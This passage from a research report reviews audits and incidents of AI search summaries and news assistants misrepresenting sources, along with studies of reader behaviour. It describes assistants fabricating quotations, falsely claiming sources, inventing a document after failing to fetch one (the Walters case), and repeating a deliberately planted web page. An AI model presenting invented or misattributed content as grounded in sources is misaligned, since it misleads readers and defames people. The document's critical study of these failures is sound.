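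| Top ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Overview links score higher than the whole first page partly because half of the first-page links lead to social media, forums and video sites, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Overview links score slightly lower than the few results that most people look at. Both studies found only small differences between overview links and the top five results.

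About 40% of the pages cited in overviews and half of the links on the first page of results had no score, because the ratings concentrate on news sites. The scores are also a poor guide to health pages. The health audit examined individual pages. It found that overviews cited the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less often than the top five results did, and cited the commercial sites WebMD and Healthline more often. Sites run by the US National Institutes of Health made up about 12% of the links in both the overviews and the top five results.

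Better sources would not necessarily make the text more reliable. Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited sites and whether the claims had support. In the health audit, the quality of the pages had at most a weak relation to the physicians' scores. If a model adds a claim that none of its pages contains, replacing those pages with more reputable ones may not prevent the error.

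### The model now in use

Google has changed its search models since these audits. In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was the new default in AI Mode, a separate feature that answers searches as a conversation. It is less clear which version generated the health overviews in September.

*Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced on 12 November that Google was bringing the model to Search worldwide. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also uses it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. All three audits predate the change.

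The new model may well answer more questions correctly, as Gemini 3 did when it replaced Gemini 2, but Oumi's results suggest that the links may not support its answers any better. Both academic teams have published their code and data, so other researchers can run the same tests on the current version.

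## Audits of AI assistants on the news, and documented incidents

Automatic judges did most of the checking in the audits of AI Overviews. The largest audits of assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini come from broadcasters, who had journalists read every answer. A journalist can notice that a fact went out of date last week, or that an answer gives only one side of a dispute. A detector comparing sentences with a page would miss these errors. But the broadcasters are in conflict with AI companies over the use of their articles, so their methods need a close look.

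### The BBC's first test

In December 2024 the BBC put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a search assistant. The BBC opened its website to the assistants for the test and asked them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew the subjects then judged the answers.

The BBC published the results in February 2025, and the most widely repeated figure was that 51% of answers had a significant issue of some kind. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) reports that the journalists found at least a minor fault in 91%. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) gives two narrower figures that are closer to a test of summarising. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error, and 13% of the quotations credited to BBC articles differed from the article or did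 not appear in it.

The 51% figure is higher than the 19% because it also counts weak links, missing context and opinions presented as facts. It also includes answers that did not cite the BBC.

### Twenty-two broadcasters, one set of questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, repeated the test on a larger scale. Its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The broadcasters asked the same four assistants 30 shared questions taken from their audiences' searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some added questions of their own. Each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's sources where possible.

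The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025 from the free versions of the assistants. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all, 271 journalists judged 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The published percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the common questions. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly serious effect on the answer.

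| Share of answers with a significant issue | All four | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Context | 14% | 13% | 10% | 23% | 10% |

Accuracy problems, including wrong quotations, affected 20% of answers, and the rate ranged only from 18% to 22% across the four assistants. Copilot did worst on context, probably because it wrote the shortest answers.

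Gemini's 76% came mostly from problems with its links and claims about sources, not from factual errors. In the study's raw counts, Gemini had the fewest answers with a significant factual error, 94 of 675 (14%), while ChatGPT had the most, 135 of 678 (20%). Misquotations were most common in Gemini's answers, so counting them as well narrows the gap between the assistants. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that did not include CBC. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers.

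Gemini accounted for 57% of the answers with significant sourcing problems. Without it, the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind would fall from 45% to about 34%.

The test may have provoked some of Gemini's false attributions. The EBU suggests that Gemini followed the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources only in how it worded its answers. Few people begin a question with such an instruction, so this error could be much less common in ordinary use.

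In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU gave the rate of misrepresentation as 45%. That claim is broader than the finding, because the 45% also includes accurate answers that lacked links. Of the about 2,200 answers that cited one of the broadcasters or claimed to draw on it, 15% contained a significant inaccuracy about that broadcaster's content, including misquotations. This figure is a better measure of how often assistants distort the articles they cite.

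Both figures are rates per answer. The journalists did not split the answers into claims, so the study gives no rate per claim, which would be lower.

### The broadcasters' error list

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors into 38 types, 14 of them about sourcing. Unlike the illustrations based on the fictional Pellworth page, the examples below are real errors from the study and the toolkit.

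| Error | What the assistant wrote | What the source contained |
|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation | Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". | She spoke of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". |
| Wrong attribution | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". | Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, used those words. |
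| Outdated information | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. | The BBC article was from 2006. |
| Opinion given as fact | Copilot stated that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. | A Czech politician gave this view in an interview. |
| Overgeneralisation | ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe. | Seven was the number for the UK alone. |
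| Omitted qualification | ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. | Researchers had enough data to study only 29 of the 219. |

In the last example, ChatGPT left out one fact, and a reader would conclude that climate change had worsened 11% of the events. Among the events that the researchers could study, the share was 86%. Both of ChatGPT's numbers are in the source, so its sentence could easily pass a check for unsupported claims.

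Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered the union leader's words and printed two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact, so even a fair paraphrase is misleading there.

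In its sentence about the vaccine trial, Copilot may have represented the 2006 article correctly, but it treated an article nearly 20 years old as current. Similarly, it wrote that NATO had 30 members, citing a 2023 CBC article that was right when published. Such answers can be faithful to their sources and still be false. The broadcasters count them as accuracy problems along with misreadings, which is reasonable for readers of news but makes the 20% figure a poor measure of faithfulness.

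In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one of the broadcasters that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Questions about fast-moving or disputed events caused the most trouble. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A system answering the earthquake question finds articles that were each correct when published, and has to work out which is the latest. This problem doesn't arise when a user pastes in a single article.

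### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results can be compared over about six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 14-point fall would be about 6 to 22 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

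The clearest gains were in distinguishing opinion from fact, where problems fell from 12% of answers in the first round to 3% in the second, and in context, where significant problems fell from 22% to 13%. The number of answers with no direct link to a source also fell, from 25 to one.

Better software is only one possible reason for these gains. The broadcasters had to set their questions further in advance for the second round, so fewer stories were still developing when the assistants answered, which would have made that round easier. Switching three of the assistants from business or paid versions in the first round to free ones in the second would have had the opposite effect. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o in both rounds and showed no improvement in accuracy.

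The share of questions the assistants refused also fell, from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the EBU's study. The EBU cites a much larger drop reported by NewsGuard, a company that monitors false stories online. Chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's test questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to a rise in false answers. A system that refuses fewer questions can give more wrong answers even if it has become no worse at the questions it already answered.

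### How far to trust the broadcasters

The broadcasters have a stake in the results. The EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws against AI companies and want more control over how assistants use their articles. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 participants, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Press Gazette reported that Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, responded to the first results by accusing developers of "playing with fire".

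An interested party can still report errors correctly. The EBU prints the answers beside the journalists' objections, so readers can check many of these errors. The interest is more likely to have affected borderline decisions. For example, one journalist objected that ChatGPT described measures against climate change as "positive", because some people might consider them inadequate or harmful. A reader without a broadcaster's duty of impartiality might not have noticed the word.

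The share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely between participating broadcasters, from 26% to 67%, though all of them used a common set of questions. Each broadcaster's set contained only about 120 answers, but chance would rarely produce so wide a range. The assistants may work better in some languages, and some broadcasters' websites may be easier to search. The journalists may also have applied different standards, despite shared training materials. The study's design cannot separate these causes, so its 45% figure partly depends on which broadcasters took part.

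Staff at each broadcaster reviewed every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, to confirm the evidence and the category. This mainly removes false alarms and does little to find errors that the first journalist missed, so it probably lowered the published rates.

The study also lacks a human baseline. Journalists were not given the 30 questions and a few minutes to search, and the panel did not judge the broadcasters' own articles blind. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations make these kinds of mistakes, and argues that they also have procedures for correcting them. That is a real difference, but it does not show whether people make fewer mistakes.

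The assistants had to search, choose among articles of different ages and quality, and write an answer to a question, rather than summarise one page. The test was in some ways easier than everyday use, because many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' programs from their sites but lifted the blocks while they collected the answers.

All the models tested are now out of date. ChatGPT had already moved to GPT-5 when the EBU published the study, and developers have replaced the models several times since. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October figures when it called for tighter rules on AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In 2025 it had said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. One obstacle is that checking a single answer could take a journalist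 several hours.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported that AI search tools had given wrong answers to more than 60% of queries. This much-quoted figure is higher than the BBC's, but the two are not directly comparable because this test did not involve summaries.

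The researchers took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They scored each answer on whether it had the right article, publisher and address. This tested whether the tools could find an article from an excerpt, not whether they could summarise it, so a tool could fail every query and still summarise any article it was given without a mistake.

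The test measured whether the tools could trace a text to its origin, and whether they admitted it when they could not. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. Perplexity got 37% of the queries wrong, and Grok 3 got 94%. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times out of 200, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

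The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, and also more wrong answers, because they declined fewer queries. Which version ranks higher therefore depends on whether correct or wrong answers are counted. A reader who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones may prefer a tool that sometimes declines.

Readers cannot use a wrong address to check a summary. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error pages. These results date from February 2025, and the researchers asked each query only once. In a small test by Yu and colleagues in October 2026, by contrast, newer assistants usually reported that they could not open a page.

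### False stories from state media

Chatbots did better in a more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026). NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to choose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story. One was a neutral question about whether the event had happened, and the other was worded as if the false story were true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic site that Russia had shelled.

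In mid-July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also collected ordinary search results and the AI summaries above them. An answer counted as a successful debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these was rated "muddled", and one that did none counted as a complete failure.

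The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The search summaries did so less often, but still in a majority of cases. Google's AI Overviews debunked the stories most of the time, DuckDuckGo's summaries did so less often, and Bing's did so least often, failing in most cases. Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 answers, because it showed no summary for most of the 30 questions.

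NPR then compared how often each source failed completely. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and the search summaries failed more often. The rule was generous to the search results, which failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. One good link was enough to pass, even if the reader had to pick it out from several bad ones. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive and partly explains why the search summaries compared poorly.

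The experiment doesn't show why chatbots did better than search summaries. Chatbots may run more searches or use more computation on each answer, whereas a search engine has to produce its summary almost at once. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers included helpful context and links. The first objection is fair if the results are read as an overall error rate, but it matters less for the comparison, since every product got the same questions.

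A chatbot would pass this test by contradicting a propaganda site, whereas an accurate summary of the site would fail. The good results therefore show that chatbots had become fairly good at judging sources, which matters for answering questions from the open web. They are not evidence that the same chatbots preserve the details and caveats of a page they are asked to summarise.

When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video that impersonated it. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, where many readers would never see it. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar weakness in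 chatbots, which can get their facts right and still make conspiracy theories seem more credible by judging context poorly.

### Five incidents and the step that failed

Most people know about errors in AI summaries from single embarrassing cases. Such a case shows that an error is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the correct summaries. A system that wrote 100 million summaries a day and made an absurd mistake in one out of a million would still make 100 absurd mistakes a day. Absurd errors, such as a recommendation to eat glue, also get more attention than subtle ones, such as dropping the words "in adults aged 50 to 70".

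Incidents are more useful than audits for finding the causes of errors, because when the page and the summary are both public, it is often possible to tell which step between them failed.

Apple's iPhone feature for summarising news alerts introduced errors that were not in the original alerts. In December 2024 the BBC complained that an iPhone had displayed, under the BBC's name, a false statement that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. A few weeks earlier, the same feature had turned a *New York Times* alert about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". In January 2025 it showed Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps that month.

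The phone already had the full text of the alerts, so summarising them involved no search or web page. But an alert is already a summary, usually one sentence long, with few words that can be cut. Shortening "arrest warrant" to "arrested" saves space but changes the claim, because it drops the word "warrant".

In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews to the American public, someone searched for a way to stop cheese sliding off pizza. The overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. The error came from a bad choice of source, as users traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Google acknowledged the error and said it had limited the use of satire and forum posts in overviews.

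The advice summarised the joke faithfully, so a detector that compared it with the Reddit page would have passed it. But the overview presented it as an instruction from Google, while readers on Reddit could see that an anonymous user had written it, among other jokes.

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily someone could cause such a failure on purpose. Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first, and cited a nonexistent championship. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking to people who asked about the subject, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

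Germain's text was visible to readers, unlike the hidden instructions some page owners plant. The systems found the page and reported its contents correctly, but did not treat a single personal website as poor evidence. Nobody else had written about the topic, so they had little to compare it with. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools generally give more inaccurate information when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

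In December 2025 a First Nation community near Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender. News reports traced the false statement to articles about another man with the same surname. Those articles may have been accurate, but the AI Overview wrongly combined them with material about the musician. The community apologised to MacIsaac.

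A court has ruled on a similar accusation, which ChatGPT produced when asked to summarise a web page. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then gave it the complaint's web address. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open web pages, but when Riehl tried again, it produced a summary saying that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The real complaint did not mention Walters.

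The model failed to fetch the document and invented one instead. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that Riehl had soon established that it was untrue. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the output had caused any damage.

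The ruling therefore depended heavily on the fact that the reader did not believe the summary and never published it. The people who cancelled MacIsaac's concert believed what they read and acted on it, which would make a claim like MacIsaac's harder to dismiss even under the Georgia court's reasoning, though a Canadian court would apply different law.

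## Surveys and experiments on readers

The harm from faulty summaries depends on how many readers check them, as Frederick Riehl did. Most of the direct evidence on how many readers check comes from records of people's clicks.

### Clicks after an AI Overview

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who let the centre record their browsing in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They opened a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

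These figures alone don't show that overviews make people click less, because Google shows overviews more often for questions, and a sentence or two can answer many questions. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues accounted for the wording of each search and each person's habits. The gap in clicking remained, though it was smaller for longer searches. They still describe it as an association, not an effect.

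In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the cause with a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed an extension in their desktop browsers for two weeks. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

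| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to other sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks to other sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews therefore cut clicks to other sites by 38%. (PPC Land reports a figure of 39.8% in the paper's June revision.) The small differences in the lower half of the table could be due to chance, as expected, since the extension changed nothing on those pages. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them.

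The remaining 295 people got Google's conversational AI Mode for every query. They clicked through to other sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for all searches in the group that saw Google as usual. Many in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways round the extension, so this comparison is much weaker.

In 72% of searches with an overview, the person visited no other site, so they can't have compared the overview with its sources. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because someone may click to buy a ticket, and someone who only wanted the time of a match may have no reason to look further. People can also check an answer by running another search, but those who saw overviews did not search measurably more often than those who didn't.

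When people do click, they seldom choose the overview's own links. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that these links drew about 8% of all clicks. Pew's figures imply a similar share, about one click in nine on pages with an overview.

If people open a cited page on 1% of visits, and no more often when the overview is wrong, they will catch at most about one error in a hundred by following the links. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of claims. Readers may well click more often in searches where a mistake would have serious consequences, but neither Pew's figures nor the April draft by Agarwal and Sen separates those searches from trivial ones.

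### What people say they do

Surveys give a more reassuring picture. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette reports that a fifth of people said they trusted chatbots' answers, while 37% trusted the news in general. In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbots' answers.

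People who use chatbots trust them more. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots. The survey doesn't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them.

GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source. This self-reported figure is far above the 1% in Pew's records of actual browsing, but the two figures concern different products and different users. People following the news may also want the full story more than people looking up a fact.

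*First Impressions* (2026) showed participants AI summaries beside user reviews and compared what they said with what they did. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and said they would side with the reviews if the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful.

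The browser experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants first rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. Those who gave a rating below 4 still made 0.19 fewer clicks per search when an overview appeared. Those who gave a rating of 4 or higher made 0.27 fewer, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

People who distrust chatbots may avoid their errors by not using them, and only 4% of people in the UK use one for news. Distrust protects people less from errors in AI Overviews, which appear whether or not the searcher wants them.

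### Memory after a faulty summary

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether a summary could mislead people about something they had seen for themselves. The source was a video, not a web page. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), it was a 25-second animated clip in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. One version had a stop sign at the junction and the other had a yield sign.

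The researchers first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each version five times, in at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details.

These results don't carry over to text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate in Vectara's late 2025 comparison of text summaries, so its errors here probably came from interpreting the video. The test also used only two nearly identical clips and one prompt.

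In the second part, 328 adults watched one of the clips. A day or two later they read a summary of it and took a memory test. Some summaries named the wrong sign. The researchers had added this error by editing AI-written text, so that everyone in the misled group saw the same kind of mistake.

Among people whose summary matched the clip, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. The question had only two options, so people who had forgotten the sign and ignored the summary would have been right about half the time. Some participants surely remembered the sign, so many of the others must have picked the one they had read about.

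It is less clear that the summary altered their memories. Someone who had never noticed the sign could have taken the answer from the text, and the test would count this as a false memory. An accurate summary would help the same person, so the gap of 39 points combines the harm of a wrong summary with the benefit of a right one. The timing may also have widened the gap. In 1978, psychologists ran a similar experiment with slides of a car accident and found that misleading information did more damage when people received it just before the test than straight after the event.

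Whichever explanation is right, the participants gave wrong answers about an event they had witnessed. Most readers of a web summary have never seen the page, so they have no memory of it that could make them doubt the summary. But unlike the participants, who could not replay the clip, these readers can open the page.

The experiment tested a swapped detail, not an omission, although the models' most striking failure was omitting the collision. A witness to the crash would probably notice that an account left out the collision, but someone who had only the summary would not.

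### Broad claims and polished prose

Readers can also infer more from a summary than its words strictly mean. In *Generics in science communication*, by Peters and colleagues, laypeople judged generic statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did.

A scientist who writes "evening walks improve sleep" may mean an average difference in one group of adults and expect readers to understand that. A layperson is more likely to read it as a statement about people in general. Models often write such sentences when they summarise research, so the summary can broaden a finding and its reader can broaden it further. The study measured how people interpreted statements, but not whether they acted on them.

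Expertise in a subject doesn't necessarily help readers recognise a model's writing about it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with expertise in machine learning three abstracts of the same research paper. The paper's authors wrote one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024, produced the other two, one by editing the authors' abstract and one from the full paper. In half the design, participants were told who had written each abstract, and in the other half they had to guess. They couldn't reliably tell, though they were confident in their guesses.

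Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully model-written ones lowest. But trustworthiness ratings don't measure accuracy, because readers who see only an abstract can't know what it leaves out. Editing can make a sentence clearer but also more certain than the original, as newer models' paraphrases often were in tests by Belem and colleagues. Editing could therefore raise readers' trust in a claim while making it less faithful to the original.

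### Labels, links and warnings

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written their summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this made no difference to how often the wrong sign misled them, nor did their trust in AI or their familiarity with it.

Labels do change what people say about a text. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in the people or organisations that had used it. But lower trust may not lead readers to check more. Participants in the memory experiment had no sources to check, so their results don't show whether a label would make a web user open one.

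If a label appears on every summary, readers also can't tell from it which summaries are wrong. A warning such as "this page has been corrected since we last read it" would give them a specific reason to check the page, but the memory experiment tested only the author's identity.

Readers can check a summary by following its links, but few do. In Pew's data, 88% of the overviews cited at least three sources. However, Chapekis and colleagues point out that on a phone an overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Agarwal and Sen suggest making the links more prominent. *First Impressions* proposes showing people afterwards which source had swayed them. Neither idea has yet been shown to make people check more.

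### Which errors a reader can find

Even readers who check a summary will find some errors much more easily than others. If a summary of the fictional Pellworth page states that the walkers gained 42 minutes of sleep a night, a reader can search the page for "minutes" and find within seconds that the figure is 24. An altered quotation or an invented sponsor is just as easy to catch, because a search for the words finds nothing.

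When a summary omits a caveat, the reader has nothing to look up. If the summary reports that the walkers gained more sleep but leaves out the warning about self-selection, a reader who checks the claim will find a nearly identical sentence on the page and may trust the summary more.

On this page the warning is the next sentence, so a reader who opened the page would probably see it. On a longer page, it might be twenty paragraphs away. Links that open at a highlighted passage make this worse in one respect, because they take the reader straight to the words that support the claim and skip any caveat elsewhere. To be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important, the reader has to read the whole page, so the summary no longer saves any time.

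An expert, such as a sleep researcher, would want to know whether the clinic had assigned people at random, and would notice that the summary leaves this out. A reader without that training is less likely to notice the omission, and may also interpret the finding more broadly.

The tests on clinical notes found that a model can detect uncertainty in a source and still leave it out of the summary. Asking the system a direct question may therefore recover a missing caveat, but readers have to think of the question themselves, and they have no reason to ask it if they see only the summary.
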